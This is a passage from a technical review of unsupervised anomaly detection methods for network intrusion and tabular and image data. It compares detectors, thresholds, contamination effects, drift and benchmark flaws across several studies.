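In *Hybrid Quantum-Classical Autoencoders for Unsupervised Network Intrusion Detection*, Rasyidi, Alhussein and colleagues (2025) scored the same autoencoders both by reconstruction error and by an isolation forest fitted to the latent codes. They used the UNSW-NB15, NSL-KDD and CIC-IDS2017 datasets. Some of the autoencoders were ordinary, and others had a simulated quantum layer in the encoder.

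Across the quantum versions, reconstruction error had an average AUC of 0.904, compared with 0.828 for the isolation forest. On every dataset, the best model of each type also used reconstruction error. For ordinary autoencoders, the best AUCs were 0.898 on UNSW-NB15, 0.960 on NSL-KDD and 0.942 on CIC-IDS2017, and the best quantum versions were within 0.007 of these.

The isolation forest's results also varied more across settings and datasets, with a standard deviation of 0.095 compared with 0.058. The choice of score mattered more than any other design choice. Making the autoencoder variational lowered the mean AUC by 0.022, and moving the quantum layer from early to late in the encoder lowered it by 0.013.

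In the planet experiment, the codes worked better than the reconstruction error because noise dominated the error. Here the encoders may have discarded much of what distinguishes attacks from normal traffic. But an isolation forest splits the data along one coordinate at a time, so an OC-SVM, which Rasyidi and colleagues didn't try, might have done better on the same codes.

A classifier trained with labelled attacks had an AUC of 0.999 on CIC-IDS2017, but averaged only 0.850 when each attack type in turn was left out of its training data. The ordinary autoencoder, which never trains on attacks, also dropped between the two tests, from 0.942 to 0.846, so the classifier's drop may not be due only to new attacks. The second test gives each attack type equal weight, so a few rare types that are hard to detect can pull the average down.

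### Setting a threshold from normal traffic

A threshold at the 95th percentile of held-out normal scores flags about 5% of normal traffic, however good the detector is. Suppose a network carries a million flows a day, of which 100 are attacks. The detector then raises

$$999{,}900\times 0.05\approx 50{,}000$$

false alarms a day. Even if it catches every attack, only 100 of 50,095 alarms are true, or 0.2%. At one minute per alarm, checking them all would take more than a hundred people working eight-hour shifts.

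This problem doesn't show up in the test sets because attacks are common in them. Attacks make up 17% of the OCSVM-AE test set, where about 80% of the detector's alarms are correct. If the detector had the same detection and false-alarm rates on the network above, 0.2% of its alarms would be correct.

A higher threshold reduces false alarms but increases the number of missed attacks. We can estimate this increase by assuming that the scores of normal flows and attacks follow Gaussian distributions with equal spread, far enough apart to give OCSVM-AE's AUC of 0.974.

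| Percentile used as threshold | False alarms a day | Attacks caught out of 100 | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95th | 50,000 | 87 | 0.2% |
| 99th | 10,000 | 66 | 0.7% |
| 99.9th | 1,000 | 37 | 4% |
| 99.99th | 100 | 17 | 14% |

Real scores won't follow these curves exactly, and another detector with the same AUC could do much better or worse at the strictest thresholds. Analysts can also reduce their work by grouping alarms from the same machine. Still, a detector for this network needs a false-alarm rate near 0.01%, and the AUC hardly depends on performance at that rate.

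Such a strict threshold also requires a lot of normal data. OCSVM-AE's developers held out about 18,000 normal flows, enough to estimate the 95th percentile well. Setting the threshold at the highest score among them would produce 54 false alarms per million flows on average, but in any one case the number could easily be 3 or 160. The flows must also be held out from training. Rasyidi and colleagues took their 95th percentile from the training flows, which tend to have lower errors than new flows, so the false-alarm rate would probably exceed 5%.

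### How unnoticed attacks change the detector

Traffic recorded on a live network may include an unnoticed attack. An autoencoder trained on this traffic learns to reconstruct that kind of attack, so its reconstruction error on such attacks falls. The features also change, because the code has to describe the attack as well as normal traffic.

An OC-SVM's boundary can also expand to include the attack. Suppose a share $c$ of the $N$ training flows are copies of one attack flow, far from all normal flows. Each copy can have a weight of at most $1/(\nu N)$, so together they have at most $c/\nu$. Their kernel value is 1 with each other and practically 0 with normal flows, so the kernel sum at the attack is also at most $c/\nu$. The OC-SVM therefore rejects the attack only if

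$$c<\nu\rho.$$

With $\nu=0.05$ and a threshold of $\rho=0.3$, a one-class SVM accepts an attack as normal once copies of it make up 1.5% of the training data, even though $\nu$ lets up to 5% of the training flows fall outside the boundary. Scattered attacks are less harmful because each one adds little to the others' scores. Floods of nearly identical requests, which attackers use to overload a server, are close to the worst case.

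Attacks in the held-out data also shift the threshold, especially if it is strict enough to keep false alarms manageable. For example, if the highest-scoring 0.1% of held-out flows are attacks, the 95th percentile hardly changes. But the 99.99th percentile then falls among the attack scores, and a detector that uses it as the threshold misses nine in ten attacks of the same kind.

In *Deep Learning for Network Anomaly Detection under Data Contamination*, Nkashama, Masakuna and colleagues (2024) added attacks to the training data and measured how much detection worsened. The table gives the mean F1 over 20 runs on the old KDDCUP dataset and the more recent CSE-CIC-IDS2018.

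| Detector | KDDCUP, clean | KDDCUP, 12% attacks | CSE-CIC-IDS2018, clean | CSE-CIC-IDS2018, 12% attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.938 | 0.699 | 0.602 | 0.234 |
| DAGMM | 0.938 | 0.407 | 0.417 | 0.159 |
| ALAD, based on a GAN | 0.947 | 0.826 | 0.495 | 0.350 |
| DUAD, which filters its training data | 0.968 | 0.913 | 0.573 | 0.433 |
| Autoencoder with centred codes | 0.947 | 0.933 | 0.630 | 0.420 |

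Contaminated training data makes every detector worse, as Sohn and colleagues also found when they trained both stages on contaminated images. DAGMM's performance drops most, which is consistent with Nguyen and Ngo's objection that it may fit one of its Gaussians to the anomalies. These figures also overstate performance, because Nkashama and colleagues set each threshold to maximise F1 on labelled flows.

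The autoencoder with centred codes is their own design. It adds Deep SVDD's penalty on the distance from a centre, $\lambda\|z-c\|^2$, to the reconstruction loss, but the network learns the centre $c$ along with its weights. The design works very well on KDDCUP and less well on the newer data. Rasyidi and colleagues found no significant effect from the same penalty, but they didn't deliberately contaminate their training data.

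### Filtering the training data

DUAD repeatedly clusters the training data and keeps only the clusters with low variance. On KDDCUP, where most attacks look different from normal traffic, this filtering removes enough attacks to preserve most of the F1. On CSE-CIC-IDS2018, some attacks closely resemble normal traffic, and F1 still drops by 0.14.

*Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (Masakuna, Yacine and colleagues, 2026) introduces Bopeto, a method that filters the data once, before any detector is trained. Bopeto trains an autoencoder for only ten rounds. After each round, it measures the cosine similarity between every item and its reconstruction, which compares the direction of the two vectors but not their size. Items whose similarity changes erratically from round to round are suspect, so Bopeto uses an isolation forest to pick out the unusual ones and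 deletes them. The user doesn't need to know how many anomalies there are.

The table shows how much the filter changed F1 on four network datasets.

| Detector | CICIoT | IDS | KDD | Kitsune |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.00 | +0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Deep SVDD | +0.03 | +0.18 | +0.11 | +0.08 |
| OC-SVM | +0.09 | +0.21 | +0.02 | +0.03 |

Filtering does not improve the autoencoder's results on three of the four datasets. On the KDD data, the autoencoder already had an F1 of 0.93 without filtering, so contamination seems to have done little harm. This is hard to reconcile with the large losses that Nkashama and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, measured for autoencoders on similar data.

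Bopeto works poorly once anomalies exceed about 23% of the data, because it relies on their being rare. It also deletes some normal items, even from clean data, though it keeps at least 90% of them. Many of the deleted items come from sparse regions, so they are probably unusual but legitimate. If the detector then flags all such items, and the user sets the 95th percentile on filtered data as well, the false-alarm rate could be as high as

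$$0.10+0.90\times0.05=14.5\%.$$

Setting the threshold on unfiltered data avoids this, but any attacks in the data can then influence the threshold. A small held-out set that an analyst has checked by hand would be safer than either option, though too small to set the strictest thresholds.

### When normal traffic changes

A new application or a software update can change normal traffic overnight. *Drift-Based Dataset Stability Benchmark* (2025) notes that traffic datasets soon become obsolete because each covers only the period when it was collected. A threshold set on such a dataset becomes obsolete for the same reason.

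When the scores of normal traffic drift upward, a stricter threshold becomes outdated sooner because its false-alarm rate grows by a larger factor. For example, if normal scores follow a Gaussian distribution and their average rises by half a standard deviation, a threshold at the old 95th percentile flags 12.6% of normal traffic instead of 5%, about 2.5 times as many false alarms. A threshold at the old 99.99th percentile flags 0.064% instead of 0.01%, more than six times as many.

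Recomputing the percentile on last week's traffic restores the intended false-alarm rate, but not the detector's ability to rank attacks above normal flows, which may require retraining. If an attack was under way last week, the new threshold may be too high to catch it. An attacker could exploit this by increasing activity slowly.

Moving a detector to another network is a harder test. *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Campos, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which four unsupervised methods, including an autoencoder and an OC-SVM, did well when trained and tested on the same dataset, either CIC-IDS2017 or CSE-CIC-IDS2018. When they were trained on one and tested on the other, accuracy fell by about a quarter on average, although the same tools had generated the normal traffic in both.

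Studying gradual change requires recordings that span years. *Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) cites MAWIFlow, a benchmark with traffic from 2011 to 2021.

### Easy and faulty benchmarks

The older datasets are too easy. With clean training data, all the detectors that Nkashama and colleagues tested had an F1 above 0.9 on KDDCUP, but none exceeded 0.7 on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 or Kitsune. The share of attacks also affects F1, but it is similar in all three datasets (17% to 23%), so it doesn't explain this gap. It does raise scores on NSL-KDD, a cleaned version of KDDCUP in which 48% of the flows are attacks. Flagging every flow would give an F1 of 0.65 on NSL-KDD, but only 0.29 on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, where 17% are attacks. After training on data with 12% attacks, the autoencoder had an F1 below 0.29 on CSE-CIC-IDS2018.

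CIC-IDS2017 has more serious faults. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025) lists duplicated packets, wrongly constructed flows, inconsistent timestamps and labelling errors. *Binary and Multiclass Cyberattack Classification on GeNIS Dataset* (2025) reports that the creators of CIC-IDS2017 also implemented one of the attacks incorrectly.

Even the corrected version contains many duplicates. Campos counts 230,869 port scan and infiltration flows in it. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) removes exact duplicates and flows with conflicting labels, which leaves only 7,731. A detector that catches one copy of a flow catches every copy, so a single easy case can count thousands of times in the AUC.

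Campos also shows that results depend heavily on how the data are split into training and test sets. He trained classifiers on labelled attacks in CIC-IDS2017. When he split the flows at random, the best F1 was 0.997. When he kept each attack campaign entirely in either the training or the test set, it was 0.596. Splitting by campaign gave 0.949 on the corrected dataset, so errors in the original data probably caused much of the drop. But he kept only successful attacks in the corrected data, which may have made the task easier.

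One-class detectors can benefit from training on part of a normal session when the rest is in the test set, though they can't benefit in this way from attack campaigns because they don't train on attacks. Rasyidi and colleagues drew their CIC-IDS2017 training flows at random from the same four days as the test flows. The OCSVM-AE data were also sampled at random, and Campos rejected that type of dataset because it doesn't preserve the time boundaries needed to separate campaigns. Training on the earlier days and testing on normal traffic from a later one would give a more realistic false-alarm rate.

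## Tables and images compared: how data and tuning change the winner

The OC-SVM had the lowest AUC of any detector on the intrusion data, yet it did as well as any other classifier on Sohn and colleagues' contrastive features. In *Comparison of Anomaly Detectors*, Škvára, Franců and colleagues (2020) looked for the causes of such reversals by running 26 detectors on 40 tabular datasets and 6 image datasets under the same rules. They traced most of the variation to the kind of data and anomaly, and to whether known anomalies are available for choosing settings.

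### One protocol for 26 detectors

Eight of the 26 detectors are classical, including the OC-SVM, nearest neighbours and the isolation forest. The neural ones include normalizing flows, several kinds of autoencoder, Deep SVDD, DAGMM and four GANs. Two detectors work in two stages, passing a variational autoencoder's codes to an OC-SVM or a nearest-neighbour detector. Škvára and colleagues ran 24 of the detectors on tables and 12 on images.

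For each detector and dataset, the study tried 100 random combinations of settings such as network size, learning rate and kernel. It split the normal data at random into 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. Half the anomalies went to validation and half to testing, so no detector was trained on anomalies. For MNIST-C, the MVTec photographs and the tabular datasets, the study repeated this with five splits. Training all 1.36 million models took 9,619 days of processor time.

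When the validation data contained known anomalies, they chose the setting with the highest AUC on that data. When the validation data was clean, they used default settings from the literature for the classical detectors, and for each neural detector they chose the setting that gave normal validation items the lowest anomaly scores.

They also separated statistical anomalies, which lie where normal data are improbable, from semantic ones, which differ in meaning. For a detector trained on photographs of birds, mostly against the sky, a bird on grass is a statistical anomaly and an aeroplane in the sky is a semantic one. After looking through the images, they classed the anomalies in MNIST, MNIST-C, the clothing images and three MVTec categories as statistical. They classed those in CIFAR-10 and SVHN2, a collection of house numbers, as semantic because the backgrounds are prominent.

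The tabular datasets contain mostly statistical anomalies by design. Thirty-two of the 40 datasets began as classification problems, and Škvára and colleagues kept only anomalies that were clearly separate from the normal class. This selection favours detectors that measure distance or density.

### Different winners on tables and images

The table gives average ranks among 24 detectors for tabular data (lower is better) and mean AUCs for images. "Known" and "clean" are the two ways of choosing settings. The feature-matching GAN (fmGAN) trains its generator partly to match the features that the discriminator computes for real items, much as Kliger and Fleishman did.

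| Detector | Tables, known (rank) | Tables, clean (rank) | Statistical images, known (AUC) | Statistical images, clean (AUC) | Semantic images, known (AUC) | Semantic images, clean (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC-SVM | 2.9 | 6.0 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Nearest neighbours | 8.4 | 6.0 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Variational autoencoder | 6.5 | 10.4 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
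| OC-SVM on its codes | 6.8 | 11.6 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Nearest neighbours on its codes | 11.0 | 10.7 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Deep SVDD | 16.2 | 16.6 | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| GANomaly | 10.3 | 11.6 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| fmGAN | 11.4 | 14.8 | 0.89 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.50 |

On tabular data, a plain OC-SVM ranks first when settings are tuned using known anomalies, but its lead over the variational autoencoder, with or without an OC-SVM on the codes, is not statistically significant. With tuning on clean validation data, nearest neighbours ranks first, though the OC-SVM has the same average rank to one decimal place.

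Both one-class classifiers rank outliers better using a table's raw columns than using the autoencoder's codes, whether or not known anomalies are used to choose the settings. Many of these tables have fewer than 20 columns, so an encoder has less irrelevant variation to remove than in an image, and compression can discard useful information. On statistical images, the codes raise the OC-SVM's AUC from 0.88 to 0.93 when the settings are chosen with known anomalies, but only from 0.80 to 0.82 when they are chosen without them.

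The comparison may understate how well two-stage detectors can perform. Škvára and colleagues chose each encoder by how well its own autoencoder detected anomalies or reconstructed normal items, and only then fitted the second-stage classifier. The digit experiments suggested that the features that work best for reconstruction can be worse for a later classifier.

No detector does well on semantic anomalies. Škvára and colleagues built one that just counts blue pixels to show how little some detectors learn. With aeroplanes as the normal class, it reached an AUC of 0.68, while the twelve real detectors scored between 0.50 and 0.69 with clean validation. With cars as the normal class, the variational autoencoder's AUC was 0.36, so it usually rated other objects as more normal than cars. Škvára and colleagues suggest that someone has to specify which aspect of an image matters, since a blurred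 photograph could count as an anomaly too.

### How 100 attempts turn labels into training

Choosing among many settings with labelled anomalies is a form of supervision. It can also make a detector look better than it is. Suppose a researcher measures the AUC of 100 settings on validation data, with a random error whose standard deviation is 0.05. That is roughly the error to expect from 35 known anomalies and plenty of normal items at an AUC of 0.70. The largest of 100 independent Gaussian draws lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. If every setting has a true AUC of 0.70, the best one will therefore appear to have an AUC of

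$$0.70 + 2.5\times0.05 = 0.825.$$

On new data it falls back to 0.70. If the settings really differ, part of the gain is real. Let their true AUCs have mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, and let $e$ be the standard deviation of the measurement error. For Gaussian values, the winner's expected scores are

$$\text{validation: } m+2.5\sqrt{s^2+e^2}, \qquad \text{new data: } m+\frac{2.5\,s^2}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}}.$$

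The table applies this to three imaginary detectors with $e=0.05$.

| Detector | Average setting | Spread of settings | Winner on validation data | Winner on new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All settings equal | 0.70 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| Steady | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Erratic | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.82 |

The steady detector is better by 0.10 on average for a user who has no labels and picks a setting at random, but the erratic detector is better by the same margin for a user who has labels. The inflation on validation data would be smaller in practice than in this example, because all the settings are evaluated on the same validation items and their errors are correlated.

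Škvára and colleagues avoid the inflation by reporting AUCs on separate test data, but their scores still include the real gain from supervision. On CIFAR-10, they chose settings using about 27,000 labelled anomalies, over seven times the 3,600 normal images in each training set. The test anomalies also came from the same classes as the validation anomalies, so the scores don't show how well the chosen settings would detect a new kind of anomaly. They compare the procedure to supervised classification, with the settings in place of a classifier's trained weights.

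This fits fmGAN's results on semantic images, where it ranked first with known anomalies and last without them. GANs were the detectors most sensitive to poorly chosen settings, so they resemble the erratic detector in the example.

### Choosing settings with normal data alone

The reversal also depends on the tuning rule used when the validation data has no anomalies, which is to choose the lowest scores on normal data. This rule makes sense for a probability density, because a density must integrate to 1 and so a model can't assign high density to everything. Consistent with this, all three normalizing flows, which compute a density exactly, moved up the ranking on tabular data under this rule.

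For other scores, the rule can select a useless network. If a GAN's anomaly score is one minus the discriminator's output, a discriminator that outputs 1 for every image gets the lowest possible score but an AUC of exactly 0.5. The fmGAN chosen by this rule had an AUC of 0.50 on every class in CIFAR-10 and SVHN2, which suggests this happened. Its last place is therefore weak evidence of how well an average fmGAN would do.

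Deep SVDD has the same problem, because a collapsed network maps every item to the centre and so has the lowest scores. Its AUC on statistical images drops from 0.88 to 0.65 under this rule. It still ranks first on semantic images, but its AUC of 0.59 is only 0.01 higher than the OC-SVM's. For an ordinary autoencoder, the rule selects the network that reconstructs its input best, and on digits such networks often had codes too long for good detection.

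Li and colleagues used a different rule to decide how long to train their flow-matching detector. It sorts the anomaly scores, treats the $k$ highest as presumed anomalies, and picks the training length that maximises

$$T=\frac{\mu_O-\mu_I}{\sqrt{\sigma_O^2+\sigma_I^2}},$$

where $\mu_O$ and $\sigma_O^2$ are the mean and variance of the $k$ highest scores, and $\mu_I$ and $\sigma_I^2$ those of the rest. A network that gives every item the same score can no longer win. But $T$ rewards any clear gap, including one between common and rare normal items, and it can only help with detection if the scored data contain anomalies. The choice matters, since the selected training lengths ranged from 1 to 5,000 passes through the data.

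Tuning a detector on a few labelled anomalies can give worse results than tuning it without any. When Škvára and colleagues reduced the number of anomalies available for validation, many detectors did worse than they had with clean validation. The OC-SVM's performance fell most, while that of nearest neighbours and one of the flows declined slowly. Someone with only a handful of known anomalies may do better to keep an OC-SVM's default settings and save the anomalies for a final test.

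### Kernels, scores and search methods

The OC-SVM ranked first on tables because of an unusually wide search over its settings. Most earlier comparisons used only the Gaussian kernel and tried few values of its width, a choice that also complicated the planet experiment. Škvára and colleagues also tried polynomial and sigmoid kernels. The sigmoid kernel was best on 23 of the 40 tables and the Gaussian on 13. The sigmoid kernel depends on the dot product of two items instead of their distance, so its boundary need not enclose the data. Labelled anomalies can be used to check when such a boundary works.

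With only Gaussian kernels allowed and $\nu$ fixed at 0.5, the OC-SVM's mean AUC fell by 0.06 and its average rank worsened from 2.9 to 8.1. The variational autoencoder then had the best average rank, 6.2, ahead of the OC-SVM on its codes at 6.4. The OC-SVM on the codes could still use all the kernels, so the restricted comparison favours this two-stage detector.

For variational autoencoders, how the score was computed mattered more than most changes to the model. The usual method decodes only the mean of the distribution that the encoder outputs. Drawing 100 codes from that distribution and averaging their scores almost always worked better, but took an average of 12.1 seconds per table instead of 0.11.

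Letting the decoder estimate a separate variance for each column also helped. Apart from a constant, the score for one decoded code is then

$$\sum_j\left(\frac{(x_j-\hat{x}_j)^2}{2\sigma_j^2}+\log\sigma_j\right).$$

An error of 0.5 adds 12.5 to the first term in a column where the decoder predicts errors of about 0.1, but only 0.125 where it predicts errors of about 1. An ordinary reconstruction error weights both equally, so it can miss a small fault in a very regular measurement.

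A better hyperparameter search helped the GAN-based detectors more than the OC-SVM. When Škvára and colleagues chose half of the settings by Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier results to decide what to try next, GANomaly's average rank on tabular data improved from 10.3 to 7.0 and a plain GAN's from 12.0 to 9.6. The OC-SVM's rank improved only from 2.9 to 2.8. Comparisons with little tuning are therefore likely to underrate GANs.

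The OC-SVM stayed in first place on tables, with an average rank of 3.2, when detectors were compared by the share of anomalies they caught at a 5% false-alarm rate instead of by AUC. The variational autoencoder's average rank worsened from 6.5 to 8.4, while the OC-SVM on its codes moved up to second place with 6.6. AUC may therefore slightly understate how well this two-stage detector works for users who need few false alarms.

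### How many datasets a ranking needs

Many of the differences in rank were not significant, and Škvára and colleagues call the results noisy. Even the best variants of the autoencoder ranked from about 3rd to 15th depending on the table. The researchers would have needed another 51 datasets to make the gap of 3.6 ranks between the OC-SVM and the variational autoencoder significant at the 10% level.

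The smallest significant gap in their test shrinks with the square root of the number of datasets. If 3.6 ranks is just enough with 91 datasets, then with 40 the gap must be at least

$$3.6\times\sqrt{91/40}\approx5.4.$$

With clean validation, about a dozen detectors, including the isolation forest, all three flows and the variational autoencoder, are within that distance of nearest neighbours. Their order could easily change with a different set of tables.

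Computing time is another reason to choose between detectors of similar accuracy. On tables, no detector was both more accurate and faster to train than the OC-SVM or nearest neighbours. This result depends on the tables being small, because an OC-SVM's training time grows at least with the square of the number of items. On images, Škvára and colleagues had to split the training data among ten OC-SVMs and average their scores. Nearest neighbours need almost no training but were too slow at scoring large image sets. The variational autoencoder was a good compromise on images, and they recommend it as a first choice overall.

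### Newer rankings on tables

Most recent comparisons use ADBench, a 2022 collection of 47 tabular datasets and several more built from images and text. *Kurtosis-Guided Denoising Score Matching for Tabular Anomaly Detection* (2026) explains that the image and text datasets consist of features from pretrained networks. An OC-SVM fitted to those features is in effect a two-stage detector whose network was trained on other data.

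In their October 2025 study, Li and colleagues compared 45 detectors on the 47 tables, training on half of the normal items. Their own detector, TCCM, had the best average rank by AUC, 5.7. A nonparametric version of DTE, a detector based on diffusion models, came second, followed by LUNAR and kernel density estimation. A plain autoencoder was also in the leading group, the detectors that statistical tests could not distinguish from the top-ranked one. The OC-SVM was in this group by area under the precision-recall curve, but not by AUC.

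The leading group did not include Deep SVDD, AE-1SVM or any of the five GAN detectors. Li and colleagues write that two-stage detectors often struggle to learn useful features, but none of their 44 baselines is an autoencoder followed by a separate one-class classifier. They also ran every baseline with default settings but adjusted TCCM's training length for each dataset, so tuning may explain part of TCCM's narrow lead.

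TCCM is closer to an autoencoder than its name, Time-Conditioned Contraction Matching, suggests. Its network $f$ receives an item $x$ and a time $t$ and learns to output $-x$ at every time. If $\hat{x}=-f(x,t)$, its anomaly score is

$$\|f(x,t)+x\| = \|x-\hat{x}\|,$$

which is a reconstruction error from a network without a bottleneck. Li and colleagues reject this reading because their network learns a direction of movement instead of a copy. In either case, a network that learned the task perfectly for all inputs would give every item a score of zero. They found no sign of this, though on one satellite dataset long training did make detection worse.

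TCCM's success on tables does not carry over to images. Li and colleagues trained it on handwritten 1s and tested it on telling 7s from 1s, mainly to illustrate its explanations, and it had an AUC of 0.76. Denouden and colleagues' autoencoders, also trained on 1s, had separated 1s from the other digits almost perfectly.

The evaluation protocol can greatly affect how well the nearest-neighbours method ranks. In their main experiment, Li and colleagues let it score items relative to the whole test batch, where similar anomalies can be each other's nearest neighbours, and its average AUC rank was 26.4. When they fitted it to normal items only, its rank improved to 9.2.

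*MacrOData* (Ding, Klüttermann and colleagues, 2026) shows that the nonparametric DTE ranks items in exactly the same order as their average squared distance to their nearest neighbours. The same basic idea therefore ranked second under one name and far lower under another.

Results also change when anomalies are mixed in with the normal data. *Witnesses Explain Anomalies* (2026) ranks 17 unsupervised detectors on the same 47 tables. The paper's own detector comes first with a mean AUC of 0.777, followed by the isolation forest with 0.762. The OC-SVM reaches 0.730 and nearest neighbours 0.729. Kernel density estimation, fourth in the study by Li and colleagues, is 11th here. Unsupervised tests usually fit each detector to the whole dataset, including the anomalies. This would explain the drop, since Sohn and colleagues also found kernel methods sensitive to heavy contamination.

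Neural networks have not clearly displaced older methods on tabular data. *ICLAD* (2026) cites several studies in which neural networks do not consistently beat strong classical detectors. Yi and colleagues agree that classical detectors remain competitive, but note that most of the recent top performers are neural, often trained on data with added noise or other disturbances.

The performance of GAN detectors still varies unpredictably between datasets. *Rethinking Weak Supervision in Anomaly Detection* (2026), a benchmark for detectors that can use some labels, ranks GANomaly first of 17 on a fraud dataset and last on two others.

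### Larger benchmarks and pretrained features

Ding and colleagues argue that ADBench favours simple distance-based detectors. Its anomalies mostly resemble Gaussian noise across all columns, which nearest-neighbour methods detect best, and nearly half of its datasets have fewer than 20 features. Some datasets are so easy that most detectors exceed an AUC of 0.90, some are so hard that most stay below 0.60, and a few are near-duplicates of each other.

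Their replacement contains 2,446 datasets. In 790, the anomalies are real faults, frauds and similar events, which they call semantic anomalies. Another 856 contain statistical anomalies, created by treating one class of a classification problem as normal. The remaining 800 are synthetic. They withhold the test labels of 200 datasets for a public leaderboard, so nobody can tune a detector on them.

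Using 790 datasets instead of 40 would shrink the smallest significant gap between 24 detectors from 5.4 ranks to about 1.2. However, Ding and colleagues use "semantic" differently from Škvára and colleagues, who apply the word to CIFAR-10 even though that dataset's anomalies are also other classes. A detector that does well on one kind of semantic anomaly may not do well on the other.

Some newer detectors are designed to need no tuning. FoMo-0D, which Ding and colleagues discuss, is a network pretrained on synthetic tables that scores a new dataset without further training. On ADBench it does about as well as nearest neighbours. Its training anomalies are Gaussian noise too, so this result may be partly due to the benchmark. *Adapting prior-data fitted networks for tabular anomaly detection* (2026) tests similar pretrained networks on the 47 tables, with and without anomalies in the training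 data.

On images, pretrained features have improved detection more than tuning has. The best fmGAN in the 2020 study had an AUC of 0.72 on CIFAR-10, despite being tuned with thousands of labelled anomalies. Even Hermary and colleagues' simpler detector on frozen ImageNet features later reached 0.775. On factory defects, nearest neighbours and autoencoders remain competitive when they use pretrained features, while GANs are now largely absent from the best-performing methods.
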